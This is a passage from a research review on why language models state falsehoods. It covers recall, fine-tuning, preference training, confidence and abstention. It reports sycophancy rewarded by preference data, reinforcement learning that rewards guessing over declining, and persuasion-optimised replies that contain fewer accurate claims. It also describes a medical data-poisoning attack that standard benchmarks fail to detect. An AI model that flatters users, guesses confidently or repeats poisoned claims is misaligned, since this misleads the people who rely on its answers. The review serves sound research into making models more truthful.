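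Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The model encoded far more rare facts than Kandpal and colleagues' trend would suggest, but that trend is based on document counts rather than page views, and even the subjects of little-read Wikipedia pages are better documented than most of the world's facts.

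GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. With multiple-choice answers, most models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could recognize answers that they could not produce.

In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning also helped more with rare facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

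However, the definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Reliably answering three questions but failing the fourth counts as a recall failure. The 26–34% figure is therefore not an error rate for ordinary questions. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing, because the same definitions apply to both.

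Reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two reasons. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of part of SimpleQA. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit shrank.

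The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the same list without the statement that contained the answer. The model again answered correctly, whereas meaningless text of the same length did not help.

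The intermediate facts a model recalls before answering can be false. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts with correct intermediate facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

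Developers may be able to train models to recall facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can on recall questions, and that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve this.

### Training against popular wrong answers

Hu and colleagues argue that recall can also fail because a more common association interferes. For example, a model told that a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still choose Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi. They base this explanation on a theoretical model and did not count the associations in any training text.

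Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried to correct for imbalances in how often training data mentions different facts. In their hypothetical example, if a training text mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times more often than brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. On PopQA, a set of questions largely about obscure subjects, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B ranked the right answer first only 13% of the time, but had it among its 50 most likely answers 32% of the time.

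Their method first collects the answers that a model gives most often to each type of question. It then pairs the correct answer to each question with five of these common answers that are wrong for that question, and trains the model to favor the correct one. Ordinary next-word training on the correct answers continues at the same time. The researchers applied the method to models that had already completed pretraining, despite its name.

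PretrainRL, which trains a model against popular wrong answers, raised accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 38% for Qwen3-4B and from 19% to 63% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Much of the gain came from showing the model the answers, since ordinary training on them raised Qwen3-4B to 30%. But training against popular wrong answers seems to help as well, because ordinary training lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 24% to 13%, while PretrainRL raised it to 50%.

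The researchers trained the models on questions from the same benchmarks they used for testing, and their main text doesn't mention holding back any facts. The scores therefore show that the models learned the facts they were taught, but don't show that they became more accurate about rare facts in general. Training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%, although conventional fine-tuning on the facts did far more damage. The method requires a list of correct answers, which a developer could instead make available to the model through retrieval.

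### False and outdated text

Frequent and varied examples help a model learn falsehoods as well as facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a widely used training collection with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models more likely to repeat harmful medical errors. These models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

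Such a small share may matter because few documents discuss any particular medical topic, so a handful of false ones can be a large part of the training data on it. Alber and colleagues also tested a safeguard that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but judging by their figures, about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

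Consistent falsehoods may be harder for models to filter out. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial mathematical text had more trouble with errors that followed a consistent pattern than with varied ones. Popular myths are often consistent, but the experiment doesn't establish how vulnerable commercial models are to them.

Models sometimes give outdated answers even when the change happened before their training text ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates cases in which a model names someone who had left office before that point, so the text could have included the successor, from cases in which the change came later.

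*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model favors the former office holder although it can produce the current one's name. According to the summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, four pretrained models did this in 4.1–10.3% of the changes of office tested. Adding a single line with the date restored the newer name in 61–81% of these cases. Like many errors about rare facts, these are failures to recall something the model has learned.

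A model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, does not reliably indicate how current its answers are. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and found that no model's answers were consistent with a single year.

The effect of language is less clear. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, only in English, and did not examine whether a model can use facts it learned from text in another language. If frequency matters equally in every language, models should get more facts wrong in languages with less text, unless knowledge carries over between languages. Allen-Zhu and Li found some sign that it can. When they added French translations of their English biographies, accuracy rose to about 40%.

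In these experiments, models have the most trouble with facts that are rare, appear in only one wording or have changed. The experiments do not show whether a finished assistant would guess at such facts or decline to answer. Kandpal and colleagues scored "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and Calderon and colleagues asked for short answers and excluded unattempted questions from their grades. Two assistants built from the same pretrained model have the same gaps in knowledge, but depending on how developers fine-tuned them, one may invent a birthday where the other says "I don't know".

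## Experiments on fine-tuning

Researchers have tested how each kind of fine-tuning, including training for a particular tone or purpose, affects whether a model's answers are true. They have worked mostly on models with public weights.

### New facts in the example answers

A developer's example answers may include the birthday of a minor politician who never appeared in the pretraining text. Nothing the model learned from that text distinguishes the date from a guess. Several researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old.

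The researchers first sorted questions such as "Where is Paris located?" by whether the model already knew the answer. They generated 170 answers to each question, varying the sample questions that came before it and the amount of randomness in the model's output. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, and 36% of the facts were unknown. The sorting seems sound, because even after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

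The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on separate questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They performed best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when they had learned few of the unknown facts. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to performance.

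The harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts appeared with longer training. A model fine-tuned only on such facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at its best point in training and 25.8% after 50 passes, when it had memorized the whole training set. On facts that the pretrained model had reliably known, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model fine-tuned only on reliably known facts barely changed, from 40.5% to 40.0% on the full test. The best training examples were facts that the pretrained model got right only some of the time.

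Memorizing unknown facts also caused errors on types of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned, more generally, to give answers it had no basis for.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B but doubted that explanation. They tested the models on facts that the models already knew reliably and that were not in the fine-tuning data. The smallest model's accuracy on these facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy stayed at about 96% when the unknown facts were left out of the fine-tuning data.

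To find the cause, the researchers taught the model the locations of made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so training on either should have given it a habit of answering without grounds. But a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the same number about coded places lowered it by 4 points at most. Names that mixed the two styles had an effect in between.

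Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. A model represents each name internally as a list of numbers, and similar names have overlapping representations. When training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it also changes the answer to a question about Milan:

shift toward "Greece" for Milan ≈ learning rate × push toward "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

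Each such shift is tiny, but thousands of them can outweigh the stored answer, "Italy". A code does little damage because it overlaps very little with "Milan".

This is strong evidence about why models forget, but the original explanation may still be partly right. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, so they did not test whether it also guessed more about things it had never known. An experiment by Kang and colleagues (2024) is more relevant to guessing. When a fine-tuned model received unfamiliar questions, it imitated the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may therefore make a model forget some of what it knew and also encourage it to guess.

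Developers can prevent much of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass of training on known facts, then taught it the new facts while penalizing any change from the saved copy's output probabilities. The model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2.

The loss of accuracy is also smaller with ordinary fine-tuning data. After a model was trained on 15,000 general instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points without the penalty and rose by 3.1 points with it. The large losses in the earlier experiments came from training repeatedly on thousands of isolated facts.

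Another option is to remove facts the model doesn't know from the example answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 already matched their examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended this to long answers by rewriting each example to keep only claims that the pretrained model could consistently recall. This reduced false statements in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B and largely preserved their other abilities. Full filtering may not be necessary, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduces the problem. Gekhman and colleagues found that changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" prevented the decline as well, though the model then left many questions unanswered.

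### How preference training turns ratings into rewards

In preference training, raters usually compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a language model adapted to give each response a single score, *r*. They adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices according to this formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

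The predicted chance that A is chosen is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Once the reward model predicts the choices well, developers use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's responses score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

Truth does not appear in the formula, so it affects the scores only when it affects the raters' choices. If raters cannot look anything up and choose the more confident of two otherwise similar answers 70% of the time, the formula fits their choices when confidence is worth 0.85 points. The reward model will then add about that much to a confident answer, whether it is true or false. Fluency and agreement with the user can raise scores in the same way, because raters can judge both just by reading.

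In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested which features of a response predicted whether raters would prefer it. They used 15,000 pairs of responses from the company's own data, which raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

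"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic trained Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception higher than a brief, unexplained correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

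Sharma and colleagues made the false responses unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 candidates for each misconception and keeping the one that a similar reward model scored highest. These figures therefore do not measure how often ordinary training rewards falsehoods. The 95% figure may also partly reflect a preference for longer answers over curt ones.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

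One problem with such studies is that they can count agreement with a user who is right as sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They analyzed Anthropic's data and two other collections: Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on pairs of responses, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

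Raters preferred the more agreeable response over the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from claims that deserved agreement, such as valid factual ones. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters favor flattery therefore depends heavily on who they are and what developers ask them to judge.

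Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when agreement is deserved, a model trained on it may learn that agreement is rewarded in general. They also found a possible source of sycophancy that doesn't involve human raters. Developers increasingly use language models to score responses against written criteria, which may include values such as empathy and supportiveness. The researchers wrote one set of criteria that emphasized such values and another that played them down, and trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on each. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with the first set. They had picked values likely to increase it, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

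### What happens to confidence

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was 0.7 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after. The comparison covers all of the fine-tuning, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training.

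Reinforcement learning may explain the change. If a question has two possible answers and the evidence favors the first by 60 to 40, pretraining rewards a model for giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the better answer pushes the first answer's probability toward 100%. This can improve the model's answers, because always choosing the first is right 60% of the time, while choosing in proportion to the probabilities is right only 52%. But the model's probabilities no longer show that the question was uncertain.

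### Correcting the preference data

Many developers now do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training directly raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. The quantity it increases, called the margin, is

margin = log(P(winner) / P(loser)) now − log(P(winner) / P(loser)) at the start of training

DPO has the same weakness as a reward model, because if raters preferred a false response to a true one, training makes the false one more likely. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, proposed a version called F-DPO that corrects such pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response as factual or not, and whenever the preferred response was false and the rejected one was true, they swapped the two. For pairs with one true and one false response,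 they also subtracted a constant from the margin, so that training kept increasing the margin in favor of the true response until it was large.

Chaduvula and colleagues took seven finished assistants and trained them further on 45,000 pairs, which included some false responses that the researchers had generated for the purpose. GPT-4o-mini then rated the models' answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of all answers that scored below 5, which the researchers call the hallucination rate.

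| Model | Before | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, although it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before. In Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the pairs alone reduced the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and also changing the margin reduced it to 0.8%.

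The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results. A model could score well by learning to match GPT-4o-mini's judgments, including its mistakes. However, its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of answers. Accuracy also improved somewhat on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions that did not depend on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B got 50.0% right before the extra training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These results suggest that preference training need not reduce accuracy if someone checks the facts, which is easier for popular misconceptions than for obscure biographies.

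### Warmth and persuasion

Developers often want an assistant to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured how training for warmth affects accuracy. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

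The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.4 points, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

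On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so the models had not simply lost knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning as such was not the cause either. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did.

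The reason warmer wording would change the facts in an answer is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to avoid contradiction. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections, which they could have missed because they compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Commercial developers use more elaborate training and could reward accuracy and warmth together, so the effect may be a different size in their products.

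Training for persuasion can also reduce accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (preprint July 2025, *Science* December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and another model with web access checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

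In one experiment in the preprint, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This shifted opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The Llama model's weights did not change, so these effects came from choosing among its replies. Training the model on the same reward could have a larger or smaller effect.

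Training on persuasive examples had a different effect from rewarding persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became no more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points.

Persuasive models were less accurate mainly because they made more claims. The instruction that made models most persuasive was to use facts and evidence. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, since the largest Llama model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information.

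The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, because they believe the two versions are the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training was responsible. Users' preference for agreeable answers became an issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too sycophantic.

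### Rewards for correct final answers

Much of reasoning models' ability comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training avoids the raters' weaknesses, because a fluent answer gets no credit unless it is correct. But if the checking program gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", it rewards guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

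In one common fine-tuning method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model attempts a hard question 16 times, declining 12 times, answering wrongly three times and guessing correctly once, its average score is 1/16. The correct guess is 15/16 above the average, and each of the other attempts is 1/16 below it. These differences add up to +12/16 for the four answers and −12/16 for the 12 abstentions, so the model becomes more likely to answer, even though three of its four answers were wrong.

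If none of the 16 attempts is correct, they all score zero and the model doesn't change. This reward can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, two wrong answers and 14 abstentions would average −2/16, and training on them would push the model toward abstaining.

OpenAI's results for its o3 and o4-mini models fit this account. In April 2025 the company reported how they and the older reasoning model o1 did on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures for accuracy and hallucination. The other columns follow from these if both figures are shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's usage elsewhere.

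| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more true claims and more false ones. The company expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world, but said it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3. Because OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only the reward differed, these results cannot show that the reward caused the extra errors.

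Later models show that reasoning does not have to bring more false claims. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model recall facts. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for o3. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models without browsing. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

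## Experiments on whether models know what they do not know

When GPT-5-thinking-mini declined SimpleQA questions, it was probably using some signal that roughly separated the questions it could answer from those it could not. If o4-mini had declined as many questions as GPT-5-thinking-mini did, but at random, it would have given only about half as many correct answers and more wrong ones. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' answers and internal activity, and have tried to train models to act on it.

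### Where the signal appears

One sign that a model lacks a fact is that its answer changes when someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They asked a model each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program then sorted the answers into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. In the simplest version, the last step computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, from the share *p* of answers in each group:

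semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A system can decline to answer, or look the answer up, when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed from exact wordings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, averaged 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.70.

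That comparison used models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old. Even with newer models, the method cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular myth, it will give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy will be zero.

A second method uses the model's internal activity. Researchers ask the model questions with known answers and record the numbers in one of its layers as it answers each one. They train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right, and apply it to new questions. This takes only one answer per question and could in principle catch consistent errors too. But Farquhar and colleagues' classifier averaged only 0.69, and it did worse on question sets unlike those it was trained on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) got 0.55 from a simple classifier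 of this kind. Fine-tuning an entire second language model to judge the answers raised that to 0.66.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to decline a question. They broke the model's activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed others as the model answered, then turned some up or down to see whether the answer changed.

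The researchers were surprised to find that the model declines to answer by default. Features that lead it to say it has too little information are active for any question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he played chess.

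The same error can happen without any interference, when the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The mechanism responds to how familiar the name is, which does not reliably indicate whether the model has the requested fact. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may matter.

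*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar signals for people and films. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers found the signals with a tool trained on the pretrained model, which suggests that models learn to recognize names before fine-tuning.

### Calibration, discrimination and the utility tax

These experiments show that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some degree, but not that they do so reliably. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes this ability as generally weak to moderate. It also cites evidence that long reasoning can make a model worse at judging its own answers even as the answers improve.

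Good calibration can hide this weakness. Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions, and each gets 75 right.

| Invented model | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| B, first half | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| B, second half | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. If a user will accept at most five wrong answers per 100 questions, model B can decline everything in its second half, which leaves 45 right and 5 wrong. Model A's confidence is the same for every question, so it can only decline at random, and it has to decline 80 questions, leaving 15 right and 5 wrong. Under a rule such as "answer only above 80% confidence", it would decline every question. Model A's AUROC is 0.5 and model B's is 0.7.

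Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the correct answers lost in this way a "utility tax". The tax is 80% for model A and 40% for model B. They argue that it is high for real models, and that developers unwilling to accept the loss release models that guess.

To estimate its size, they simulated 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a distribution that leans high, Beta(1.8, 1), and for the wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1, 1.3). They chose both distributions to resemble published results for real models. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap between the two groups. The simulated model declined every question below a confidence threshold, which they raised until wrong answers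 fell from 25% to 5% of all questions. At that threshold, the model had discarded 52% of its correct answers.

A short calculation comes close to the same figure. For a threshold *t* on the original scores, the two distributions give

share of wrong answers kept = (1 − *t*)^1.3

share of right answers lost = *t*^1.8

Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% means keeping a fifth of them, which requires a threshold of about 0.71. That threshold also removes 0.71^1.8, or about 54%, of the right answers.

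Per 100 questions, the simulated model goes from 75 correct and 25 false answers to 36 correct and 5 false. This eliminates 20 false answers but also 39 correct ones, and 12% of the remaining answers are false.

The simulated scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues calculate that the tax would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Most of the published values they reviewed for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68–0.72 on biographies.

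Those are old models, and AUROC alone does not determine the tax. Model B has about the same AUROC as the simulation, but its tax is 40% instead of 52%. The starting error rate matters even more. A model that is wrong most of the time can often drop many errors while losing few correct answers, as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests. The 52% therefore illustrates how large the tax can be when confidence scores overlap, and is not an estimate for any current chatbot. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of correct answers against errors, because the tax can't be seen in a single summary number.

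They claim more broadly that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by encoding more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. As evidence, they plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Most seldom declined to answer and made many errors. Those that made fewer errors also gave fewer correct answers, and none combined high accuracy with few errors. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations, as one would expect if the models had no internal record of the error.

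This evidence is suggestive, but the plot compares different models in 2025 rather than following one model as it becomes more cautious. A later fall in guessing, such as Gemini 4 Argon's, counts against the claim only if the model kept its correct answers. Some researchers also believe that models represent the truth internally and that better classifiers will extract it, but Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers every obscure fact.

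### Training models to decline or to state their confidence

Even a moderate signal of what a model does not know is useless if training teaches the model to ignore it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reinforcement learning reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer against one that treated declining as no better than being wrong. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of questions, as shares of all questions.

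| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without retrieval* | | | |
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| *With retrieval* | | | |
| No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

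Without retrieval, Llama gave about one-sixth fewer correct answers when trained with TruthRL than with the other reward, and two-thirds fewer wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B lost a larger share of its correct answers, which fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. Both models avoided many more wrong answers for each correct answer lost than in the simulation, probably because they started out wrong on most questions. Llama was still far from reliable at recognizing what it did not know, since 40% of the answers it continued to give without retrieval were wrong.

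Wei and colleagues tested an older approach, which did worse. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the example answer. Without retrieval, Llama fine-tuned on these examples answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% wrongly.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also make it decline too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed rewards like TruthRL's, abstention can rise sharply early in training while accuracy falls. When a group of attempts mixes wrong answers and abstentions, training always pushes the model toward declining, even on questions it might have learned to answer with more practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for declining controls the trade-off between accuracy and avoiding errors. A moderate reward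 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of correct ones, particularly in larger models.

Training with a fixed reward teaches a model a single tolerance for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, as open rubrics require. An earlier method with the same aim had failed to make models behave differently at different targets.

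Damani and colleagues left the decision to the user and trained the model to state an accurate confidence *q* with every answer. Their reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

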